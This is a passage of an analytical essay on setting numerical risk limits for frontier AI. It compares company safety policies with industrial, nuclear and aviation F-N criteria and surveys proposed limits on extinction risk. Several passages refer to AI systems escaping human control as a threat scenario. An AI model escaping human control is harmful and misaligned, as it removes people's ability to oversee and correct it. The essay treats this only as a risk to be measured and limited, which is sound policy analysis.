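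Companies can also change a threshold when a model approaches it. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final policy published that August no longer contained them. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research running at twice its 2020–2024 pace, then replaced this with research "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but neither gave a clear justification. A chemical company whose plant fails a risk criterion can't change the criterion, because the regulator sets it.

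### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Terrorists and hackers existed before AI, so it would be unreasonable to attribute all the harm they do to a model. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a threshold for such dangers should usually cover marginal risk, the increase in risk that the model causes. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the marginal risk equals the total risk.

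Any increase has to be measured from a baseline, and there are several candidates: a world without AI, a world with the models already on sale, or a world that also contains the models competitors are about to release. The last two baselines rise as the industry advances. Suppose attacks that kill 50 or more people happen once in 10,000 years without AI, and each new model may raise the current frequency by 10 percent. After 24 releases, the frequency is

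1.1^24 ≈ 9.8

times as high, or about once in 1,000 years, although every release complied. An absolute allowance slows this down but doesn't stop it. If each model may add 1 in 100,000 per year, 24 releases bring the frequency to 0.00034, or about once in 2,900 years.

Under a test of marginal risk, neither company is responsible if two release equally dangerous models on the same day. Each can correctly point out that its own model adds almost nothing because attackers could use the other one, even though the two models together account for the entire increase in risk.

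Several companies have adopted baselines of this kind. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind's policy lets the company consider how much the model adds to the risk from competitors' models. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

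The argument for such clauses is that the public gains nothing if a careful company holds back a model when a careless competitor already sells an equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. This may be true of one company deciding alone, but it is a poor reason for a regulator to allow such clauses, because a regulator can hold all companies to the same limit.

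SB 53 has a better baseline. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot, which prevents the most direct way for the baseline to rise with each new model. The baseline could still rise if people publish chatbots' answers on ordinary websites. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't settle how to judge a model that does the work itself.

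British regulators mostly avoid the question of marginal risk because their criterion covers all the risk from a site. A chemical company can't argue that its plant adds little risk to a town that already has a dangerous plant. AI rules would come closer to this approach if they limited both each model's marginal risk and the total risk from all models, but someone would have to divide the total allowed among competing companies.

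### Proposals for quantified limits

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), which SaferAI used as the basis for its study, proposed a fuller system. A company would first state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. It would then pair measurable signs of danger with measurable standards for safeguards. For example, once a model passed a certain score on a biology test, its safeguards might have to block more than 99 percent of users' attempts to get around them. The company would use a risk model to show that each pair kept the remaining risk within the tolerance, and would stop development if it could not meet the safeguard standard. The framework connects the acceptable number of deaths to engineering targets but does not set that number.

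*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025) recommends thresholds in eight areas, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. It advises policymakers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data remain scarce. Several of these areas involve non-fatal harm, which an F-N curve would miss because it counts only deaths.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of harm in numbers wherever possible. Where the uncertainty is too great, it recommends describing a set of representative scenarios and ranking a system by how much of a scenario has come true. It would rank systems by capability only as a last resort.

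They consider cybersecurity the best place to start with numbers. Companies and governments already record attacks, and AI will probably cause small losses in poorly defended systems before it causes large ones in well defended systems. Analysts could use the small losses to correct their estimates. They would have much less opportunity to do this with biological weapons, since even one successful attack could be a disaster.

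The memo gives percentages only as illustrations, suggesting that a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. It does not define serious harm or specify a period. If serious harm meant 50 deaths and the period were a year, a 1 percent chance would be 50 times the British limit. The experts were not proposing 1 percent as a limit, but the example shows that a percentage that sounds small can easily be lenient by industrial standards.

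Caputo and colleagues also warn that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies. The risks add up, as they do for neighbouring chemical plants. If the twelve companies in SaferAI's study each reached the British limit, accidents with 50 or more deaths would happen about once every 420 years. The allowance for each company therefore depends on how many companies there are, or might soon be.

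*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation. In these industries, governments generally decide what is safe enough, and companies must prove that they meet the standard. AI companies have mostly chosen their own standards, with no continuous outside inspection. Standards in the other industries take different forms and use different units. American nuclear regulators use a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. American aviation regulators aim to keep critical failures below one in a billion flight hours. Medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects and keep collecting data after it goes on sale.

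A limit per flight hour allows more accidents as people fly more. That is tolerable in aviation because the permitted rate is so low and one crash kills a few hundred people at most. If an AI company applied the same one-in-a-billion figure to chatbot conversations, and its users had a billion of them a day, it could expect one catastrophic failure every day. An annual limit for each model or for the whole industry would not loosen as use grew.

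The nuclear limits restrict how often a reactor's core may be damaged, an approach that would be more useful for AI. Core damage may kill nobody, but it comes before most of the accidents that would. On an F-N graph, such a limit sets a frequency (F) but no number of deaths (N). The equivalent event for AI might be the theft of a dangerous model or a terrorist group acquiring a weapon. Koessler and colleagues expect the likelihood of such events to be easier to estimate than that of deaths, but think it is harder to decide how often they are acceptable. The same difficulty applies to core damage, because its tolerable frequency depends on how often the containment building would fail and how many people live nearby.

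### Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI capabilities may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

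OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigned probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two words, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement among competitors because it takes little compute to calculate, changes smoothly as models improve and doesn't require guesses about terrorists.

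Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. This can make a model much better at writing software or long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

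Even a perfect measure of ability would, like other capability thresholds, not determine how much risk a model poses. Two models with equal perplexity can pose very different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to vetted researchers. The proposal allows for this by making progress depend on adequate safeguards, but it doesn't define "adequate" numerically, just as Californian law doesn't for "material". To set a number, developers would need to agree on how often a model with those safeguards may contribute to a given number of deaths.

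## What the industrial limits imply for millions or billions of deaths

One way to set a tolerable frequency for AI catastrophes is to extend the industrial criterion lines to much larger death tolls. The result depends almost entirely on choices that regulators never made for events of this size.

### Extending the lines

The British criterion of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, extended at slope −1, gives F = 0.01/N. The Dutch line is F = 0.001/N². The individual limit of one in a million can go on the same graph if we assume that everyone on Earth is equally likely to die. A person's yearly risk is then F × N divided by 8.3 billion, which equals one in a million when F = 8,300/N.

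| Deaths in one event | British line | Dutch line | Individual limit of one in a million | British ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 8.3 times a year | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 120 | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10^21 | 1 in 120,000 | 10 billion |
| 8.3 billion | 1 in 830 billion | 1 in 6.9 × 10^22 | 1 in 1 million | 83 billion |

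For an event that kills everyone, the British line allows an annual frequency of about 1.2 in a trillion and the Dutch line about 1.5 × 10^-23. These limits differ by a factor of 83 billion, although both slopes have serious defenders. Even the British line, the more lenient of the two, allows human extinction only once in 830 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe.

The individual limit is 830,000 times more lenient than the British line at every number of deaths. It would allow an event that killed a million people at random across the world once every 120 years. An AI company could therefore cite one respectable British figure, the edge of the broadly acceptable region for individual risk, while its risk was almost a million times the limit implied by another.

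### Why the British figure is so strict

One in 830 billion may look like the result of a special horror of extinction, but it follows from giving every death equal weight. Suppose a hazard's F-N curve follows the British line exactly. The expected deaths per year from events that kill between N₁ and N₂ people are then

0.01 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only the ratio of the two death tolls matters, so each tenfold range contributes the same amount, 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023 deaths per year. For example, events with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths have a combined frequency of 9 in a million per year and kill about 2,560 people on average. Events with one million to 10 million deaths are a thousand times rarer and kill a thousand times as many.

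Extending the line from 1,000 deaths to 8.3 billion therefore raises expected deaths only from about 0.075 per year to about 0.23.

Under the Dutch line, by contrast, events with 10 to 100 deaths contribute about 0.00018 expected deaths per year, and each further tenfold range contributes a tenth as much as the one before. Events with one million to 10 million deaths contribute less than two billionths of a death per year. A regulator who applied this line would spend enormous effort to prevent an expected loss of almost zero, which is justified only if a death in a very large event counts for far more than a death in a small one.

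Anyone who finds the British figure too strict but wants to keep equal weights has to raise the line. The allowance of 0.01 expected deaths per year from a single possible accident was meant for one chemical site. If governments allowed AI 100 expected deaths per year from an event that kills everyone, the permitted frequency of that event would be one in 83 million per year. Whether 0.01 or 100 is the better comparison depends on what the original limits covered.

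### What the anchor points can support

The regulators chose their anchor points for accidents that kill tens or hundreds of people. A death toll of 8.3 billion is 166 million times as large as one of 50. HSE referred readers to techniques for extrapolating its criterion to other numbers of casualties, but it had industrial accidents in mind. One of the worst, at Bhopal in India in 1984, killed an estimated 3,000 people, according to TU Delft.

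No chemical plant can kill a million people, so every plant's F-N curve drops to zero long before that point. British and Dutch inspectors therefore never had to approve or refuse a plant because of where the limit line ran at a million deaths. The British limit at 50 deaths is based on a decision ministers made about real installations, while its value at a million deaths comes only from extending the line.

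The choice of anchor point also matters, but much less than the slope. The 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets a different one: 1 in 100,000 per year for all accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people, including later deaths from radiation. ONR considers the risk unacceptable above this level. The next table extends the three anchor points to 8.3 billion deaths at both slopes.

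| Anchor point | Yearly limit at slope −1 | Yearly limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE: 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000 | 1.2 × 10^-12 | 7.3 × 10^-21 |
| ONR: 100 deaths, 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^-13 | 1.5 × 10^-21 |
| Dutch: 10 deaths, 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^-14 | 1.5 × 10^-23 |

Changing the anchor point while keeping the slope constant moves the result by a factor of at most 500, whereas changing the slope moves it by a factor of at least 83 million. The limits for extinction therefore differ mostly because of the slope, which has little effect on the limits for the accidents that the regulators dealt with.

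Anchor points from other countries would widen the range. Koessler and colleagues cite two examples from a survey of limits for 1,000 deaths. British authorities considered 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office set the limit at 1 in a billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels. Extending both lines at slope −1 keeps the limits a factor of 100,000 apart at any number of deaths.

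A regulator could also end the line at a maximum number of deaths, above which no frequency is tolerable. HSE came close to this when it wrote that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". A cut-off avoids absurdly precise limits like 1.5 × 10^-23, but no AI developer could comply with it, because none can prove that a risk is exactly zero.

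### From one site to the world

The British and Dutch limits apply to single sites, and people in nearly every country use the leading AI models. Dutch engineers have worked out how a limit for one site relates to a limit for the whole country. According to TU Delft, a technical committee on flood defences proposed that a nation limit the risk from an activity by the rule

E + kσ ≤ 100β

Here E is the expected number of deaths per year, and σ is the standard deviation of yearly deaths. The factor k sets how much weight σ gets, and β is lower for risks that people do not choose.

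With k = 3 and β = 0.03, this rule reproduces the Dutch line. Suppose the country has 1,000 sites, each with a yearly chance p of an accident that kills n people. If such accidents are rare, E is negligible and σ is about n√(1000p). The rule becomes 3n√(1000p) ≤ 3, which simplifies to p ≤ 0.001/n². TU Delft notes only that these values match the official line, which does not prove that the government reasoned this way. But the match suggests that the line amounts to a national limit of 1/n² per year, a thousand times the limit for one site, because the limits for all 1,000 sites add up.

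Extending this national line to the world produces a contradiction. An event that kills everyone on Earth kills 17 million Dutch people, and the Dutch line, 1/N², allows that once in about 290 trillion years. The world has about 490 times the Dutch population, so if every 17 million people had the same allowance, the world's line would be 490/N², which allows the same event only once in about 140 quadrillion years. The limit becomes 490 times stricter merely from counting deaths worldwide instead of country by country. At slope −1, both calculations give the same answer, which is a practical reason to prefer that slope for a hazard that crosses borders.

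A similar calculation makes the British figure far more lenient. Suppose a country of 69 million people, about the population of Britain, tolerates 50 sites exactly at the limit, which is roughly the number of British sites that exceeded it in 2009. Their combined line is 0.5/N. Scaling this up to the world's population gives a line of about 60/N, which allows an event that kills everyone once in 140 million years instead of once in 830 billion.

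Neither figure follows naturally from British policy. Treating all of AI as one chemical site ignores how many people use it, but the worldwide figure treats 6,000 separate risks as one. Six thousand chemical sites would have accidents in different places and different times, and each accident would kill only people nearby. A public that tolerates those accidents has not agreed to a chance that one event kills everybody.

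### How scope changed the limit for rocket launches

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had to decide which dangers one limit should cover. A commercial rocket can hurt people on the ground with falling debris, toxic gas or a distant blast wave. The FAA used to limit each hazard separately, to 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these limits with one of 100 per million for all three hazards combined.

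The total allowed hardly changed, since the three separate limits of 30 added up to 90, but the new rule treats some rockets very differently. Under the separate limits, a rocket with 29 expected casualties per million launches from each hazard passed, with a total of 87. A rocket with 40 from debris and one from each of the other two hazards failed, though its total was only 42, because its risk was concentrated in one category. Both rockets pass the combined limit.

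The FAA expressed the new limit as 1 × 10^-4, with one significant digit, so a launch with a calculated risk of 149 per million rounds down to the limit and passes. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this raised the effective limit to 50 percent above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the calculations were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. For the Delta II rocket, which had failed nine times in 227 launches, equally valid methods gave estimates from under 2 percent to over 4 percent for the chance of failure on one flight.

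A regulator who limited the yearly risk from AI-enabled biological attacks, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control to one in a million each would allow a total risk of three in a million. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise stricter limits when each one covers fewer kinds of harm. They also recommend specifying where and when harm must occur to count. American nuclear regulators measure individual risk among people within one mile of a reactor and societal risk among people within 50 miles. A limit for AI would probably have to cover the whole world. If it counted only deaths within 12 months of a model's release, it would miss deaths from a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

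Like aviation's limit per flight hour, the rocket limit allows more total harm as use grows. According to eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the online text of the regulation, the combined limit still applied in August 2026, separately to each launch and each reentry from orbit. At the limit, a hundred launches per year would cause 0.01 expected casualties per year, and a thousand would cause 0.1. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety derived its recommended figure from a yearly total, which it wanted to be a third of the risk that conventional aviation poses to people on the ground. That reasoning holds only while the number of launches stays near what it was at the time. The FAA has promised to consider the number of launches when it reviews the limit. A limit for each AI model would need the same kind of review as companies released more models.

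### Dividing a world budget among ten developers

AI developers already acknowledge that the total risk matters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's view that its framework protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Someone would have to set a limit on the total risk before dividing it. Caputo and colleagues think governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk society accepts, because companies under competitive pressure may cut corners.

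For Dutch hazards, Jonkman (2007), in *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment*, proposes that a public debate first settle how much risk from an activity the nation will accept. Officials would then divide that amount among the installations, equally if the installations are identical. Otherwise, the shares would follow the scale of the activity, such as the number of flights at an airport or residents behind a dike, because more activity generally brings more benefits.

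If the world's governments adopted the line 60/N for all AI and divided it equally among ten developers, each developer would get 6/N, because frequencies add.

| Deaths in one event | All developers together | Each of ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 times a year | 1 in 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 170 |
| 1 million | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 8.3 billion | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 1.4 billion |

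This budget looks strict for extinction but far too lax for smaller disasters. It would allow an AI disaster with 50 or more deaths nearly every year, which few governments would accept. Lowering the whole line to allow such disasters at most once in 5,000 years worldwide would return it to 0.01/N. Each developer's limit would then be 0.001/N, or one in 8.3 trillion per year for killing everyone. A single line of slope −1 therefore cannot set a strict limit for 50 deaths and a moderate one for 8.3 billion.

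The shares also need not be equal. If one developer had 40 percent of the world's users, Jonkman's method would give it 24/N and leave 4/N for each of the other nine. The large developer could then run six times the risk of a small one. This makes less sense for AI than for airports. An airport's danger and benefit both grow with the number of flights, but an AI model with few users can still be the one that helps a terrorist.

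Anterola and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, below 1 for access restricted to approved users, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. If the factor for a downloadable model were 3, its developer would use up its share three times as fast. The proposal covers misuse in cyberattacks and biology. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues use the observed speed of progress instead of expected harm.

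An eleventh developer would have to take part of the others' shares, or the total would grow by 10 percent. Some risks may also fall outside every developer's share. Caputo and colleagues warn that systems from different companies could interact and cause unforeseen harm. Governments could reserve a fifth of the budget for such cases, leaving each of the ten developers with 4.8/N.

A limit might be impossible to meet even if it is divided fairly. Jonkman applied the method to floods in South Holland, which had 3.6 million of the roughly 10 million people in flood-prone areas, and the province's share of the limit was 4/N². Its actual flood risk would have met only a limit of about 100/N², which is 25 times higher. Jonkman concluded that the Netherlands needed a public discussion about whether to accept the risk or reduce it.

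### A yearly limit for something that may happen once

A chemical plant poses much the same risk every year, so a yearly limit suits it. The greatest danger from AI may instead come during a short transition, when AI systems first become powerful enough to escape human control for good. Suppose this transition lasts one year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, after which the danger is over. Averaged over a century, the risk is one in a million per year, which is a hundred times lower than the risk during the transition year.

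The same total risk, spread evenly over a hundred years as in World B, would meet a limit of one in a million every year. The chance that humanity dies out during the century is practically the same in both cases, though there may be good reasons to prefer a slower transition. A limit on the total risk of the transition would apply equally to both, but someone would have to choose how many years' allowance the transition may use. Under the world line of 60/N, one year's allowance is a one in 140 million chance of killing everyone, and fifty years' allowance is about one in 2.8 million. Using fifty years' allowance at once would leave none for any dangerous technology that came later.

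Safety regulators sometimes allow short periods of higher risk. HSE accepts that emergency services may enter the intolerable region for a short time while saving lives. The FAA's rules for aircraft engines allow short-term risks orders of magnitude above the long-term level. But in routine work, HSE expects a machine to have its guard in place no matter how briefly anyone uses it.

ONR deals most directly with temporary increases in risk. It accepts that a nuclear operator may need a period of higher risk, for example to open an old containment structure and remove its contents. This resembles the argument that humanity should pass through a dangerous transition once to reach a safer world. But the operator may not justify the risk only by its short duration, or by averaging it over a longer period, and inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending the deadline. ONR also asks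 whether the operator could reverse the situation or recover control if something went badly wrong. A developer would struggle to show this for an AI that might permanently escape human control.

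## Whether human extinction needs a stricter limit than mass death

The British and Dutch F-N lines can be extended to everyone on Earth, but no regulator chose the resulting limits. A few scientists have instead proposed limits specifically for extinction, ranging from three in a million to one in 10^22. Much of this spread comes from disagreement about whether extinction is worse than the number of deaths implies, and by how much.

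### Compton's three in a million

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million. According to Buck, calculations put the chance slightly below that limit.

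In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) found no such calculation in the Los Alamos report on the question. The report gave physical reasons why the reaction would not spread, but no probability. Hans Bethe, a central figure in that work, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the three-in-a-million figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton considered a real risk of that size about the highest acceptable in the war. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

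*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, revives the story and defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark urged companies to calculate this probability before they release such a system, and put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent. The paper gives the original number as 3 in 100,000, while the newspaper gives it as one in three million, which is 90 times lower.

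Compton's figure was a limit, whereas the Compton constant is an estimate of danger, though not of extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that losing control of an AI would not necessarily be catastrophic, just as computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

### Kent's limits for particle colliders

Kent was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and two groups also used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group put the chance of catastrophe during the collider's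 ten-year run below 2 in 100 million, and considered this bound safe.

Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so Kent argued that the bound alone could not justify the collider. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the subject at the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd". The other group had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism.

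To find an acceptable limit, Kent turned to British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board set a limit of one in a million per year for some rare events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five deaths as typical and asked how rare an event that killed six billion would have to be to cause the same expected deaths:

0.000001 × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^-15 per year

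Kent then counted the people who would never be born. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left, the loss is 10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17 lives. That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10^-22 per year. Kent thought an acceptable risk should be well below these figures.

The first step of Kent's calculation is weak because it treats the size of the exposed group as part of the Board's limit, much like the companies that tighten an individual limit when more people are exposed. The Board's limit applies to the people most exposed to a waste site, and it stays at one in a million whether that group has five members or 300. Using a group of 300 instead of five would have made Kent's limit 60 times more lenient. His 10^-15 is best read as a point on a line of slope −1 that has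 a very strict anchor point and lies about 2,000 times lower than the extended British line.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derived limits on extinction risk from three obligations: to treat future generations fairly, to keep their options open, and to let humanity complete its unfinished business. All three gave an acceptable risk of 10^-20 or less. Tonn's abstract gives no time period for this figure, but the difference between a yearly and a per-century limit is only a factor of 100. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, asked what society should do if the risk exceeded the acceptable level, and noted that few people had studied the question.

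### Russell's comparison with a nuclear meltdown

The best-known limit for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In Whitworth's late-2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell started from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year. He concluded that an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and that AI systems are therefore 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

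Russell's multiplier implies a danger of 1 in 1,000 per year, which is both one in 100 million multiplied by 100,000 and one in a billion multiplied by a million. The interview also includes estimates of 10 to 25 percent from technology executives, but gives no time period for them. The highest, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, was for catastrophic harm and not only extinction. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 per year, so Russell's claim fits the executives' lowest estimate if they meant the next hundred years.

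The multiplier would be larger over a shorter period. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a chance of more than 10 percent that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. That is about 1 percent per year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limits. These estimates concern systems that companies may build in the future, not today's chatbots. Russell told Whitworth that he doubted large language models would lead to AI that matches the human mind.

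The starting point of 1 in 10 million is also stricter than most nuclear regulation. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists industrial limits for damage to a reactor's core of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. The starting point matches only the strictest limits for a large release of radioactivity, those of Russia and France. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports that Russell used 1 in a million for a meltdown and 1 in 100 million for extinction.

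Russell's limit for extinction is more lenient per death than his limit for a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 830,000 times as many, so it would have to be 830,000 times rarer for every death to count equally. Russell asks for it to be only 10 to 100 times rarer, which gives an F-N slope between −0.17 and −0.34. His limits would allow AI to cause 8.3 to 83 expected deaths per year. They are about 800 to 8,000 times more lenient than the British line for a single site, but close to the one in 140 million obtained by scaling up the British risk to the whole world.

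Russell's range also coincides with the natural risk from asteroids. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth once in 100 million years, and allows another factor of ten because humanity might survive the impact. Several people involved in collider policy suggested an "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this one. Kent objected that almost everyone alive today will die of natural causes within 120 years, yet an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that these deaths were few compared with natural ones. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since engineers are developing ways to deflect asteroids.

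| Proposal | Highest acceptable probability | Period | Expected deaths at that limit today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 × 10^-6 | One bomb test | 25,000 |
| Russell | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | Year | 8.3 to 83 |
| Asteroid test | 10^-9 | Year | 8.3 |
| Kent, living people only | 10^-15 | Year | 0.000008 |
| Tonn | 10^-20 | Not stated | 8 × 10^-11 |
| Kent, with future people | 10^-22 | Year | 8 × 10^-13 |

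The proposals at the bottom of the table are justified only if there is a reason to treat extinction as far worse than its death toll. Proposed reasons are that extinction would prevent all future lives, that nobody could recover or learn from it, that nobody could compensate the victims, that the people at risk have not consented, and that no one should ever stake everything. Some of these reasons would justify a much stricter limit than others. The extended British line, which counts each death equally and allows an extinction risk of about one in a trillion per year, is a convenient baseline for comparing them.

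### The loss of future people

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, because the survivors of that war could rebuild and future generations could still exist. He expected most people to think the opposite.

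How much stricter the limit becomes depends on how many people might live in the future. Kent's figure of 10^17 lives would make it about ten million times stricter. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of at least 10^16 future lives, which would make it about a million times stricter.

The main objection to counting future lives is that people who never exist lose nothing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible because it kills 8.3 billion people, and the loss of future lives does not justify a stricter limit. Kent asked who would be harmed by that loss. He thought that both potential future people and living people, who would have no successors, would lose something, but conceded that each answer raises problems.

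Person-affecting views also face objections. It seems wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony, although nobody exists yet for whom refraining would be better. If possible suffering counts against creating someone, defenders of these views need to explain why possible happiness doesn't count in favor. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

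A great deal is at stake even on a person-affecting view. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, counts only people now alive when he argues that mathematicians should work on AI safety if they can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, which would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

Another objection is that, even if future people matter, there may not be so many of them. If the risk of extinction from all causes stayed at 1 in 1,000 per year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. If people lived for 100 years, only about ten more populations the size of today's would live in that time. Counting them would make the loss from extinction about eleven times the living population, which adds one order of magnitude instead of seven. At 1 in 100 per year, the factor is about two. Anyone who believes that AI is extremely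 dangerous can therefore use the factor of ten million only if they also believe that the danger will pass. Many people do, because they expect a short transition followed by a long period of safety.

A regulator who is unsure which view is right can't ignore future people. If the regulator gives 10 percent weight to the view that all 10^17 lives count, and 90 percent to the view that only the living do, the limit still becomes about a million times stricter. Large numbers dominate such an average almost regardless of the weights. Some people take this as a reason to protect the future, and others as a reason to distrust the method.

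### Whether people judge extinction uniquely bad

Kent wrote in 2003 that nobody had debated Parfit's question widely enough to tell what most people thought. Schubert and colleagues put it to several groups. They replaced Parfit's "nuclear war" with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99 percent to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted someone as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they saw a greater difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second.

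Each participant saw one of five versions of the question. One was about zebras instead of people. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third version, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, they read that the survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

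| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855, and the student one 196. The last column comes from 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Nearly all the differences from the plain question in the British and American samples were statistically significant, but the difference for sterility among Americans was not.

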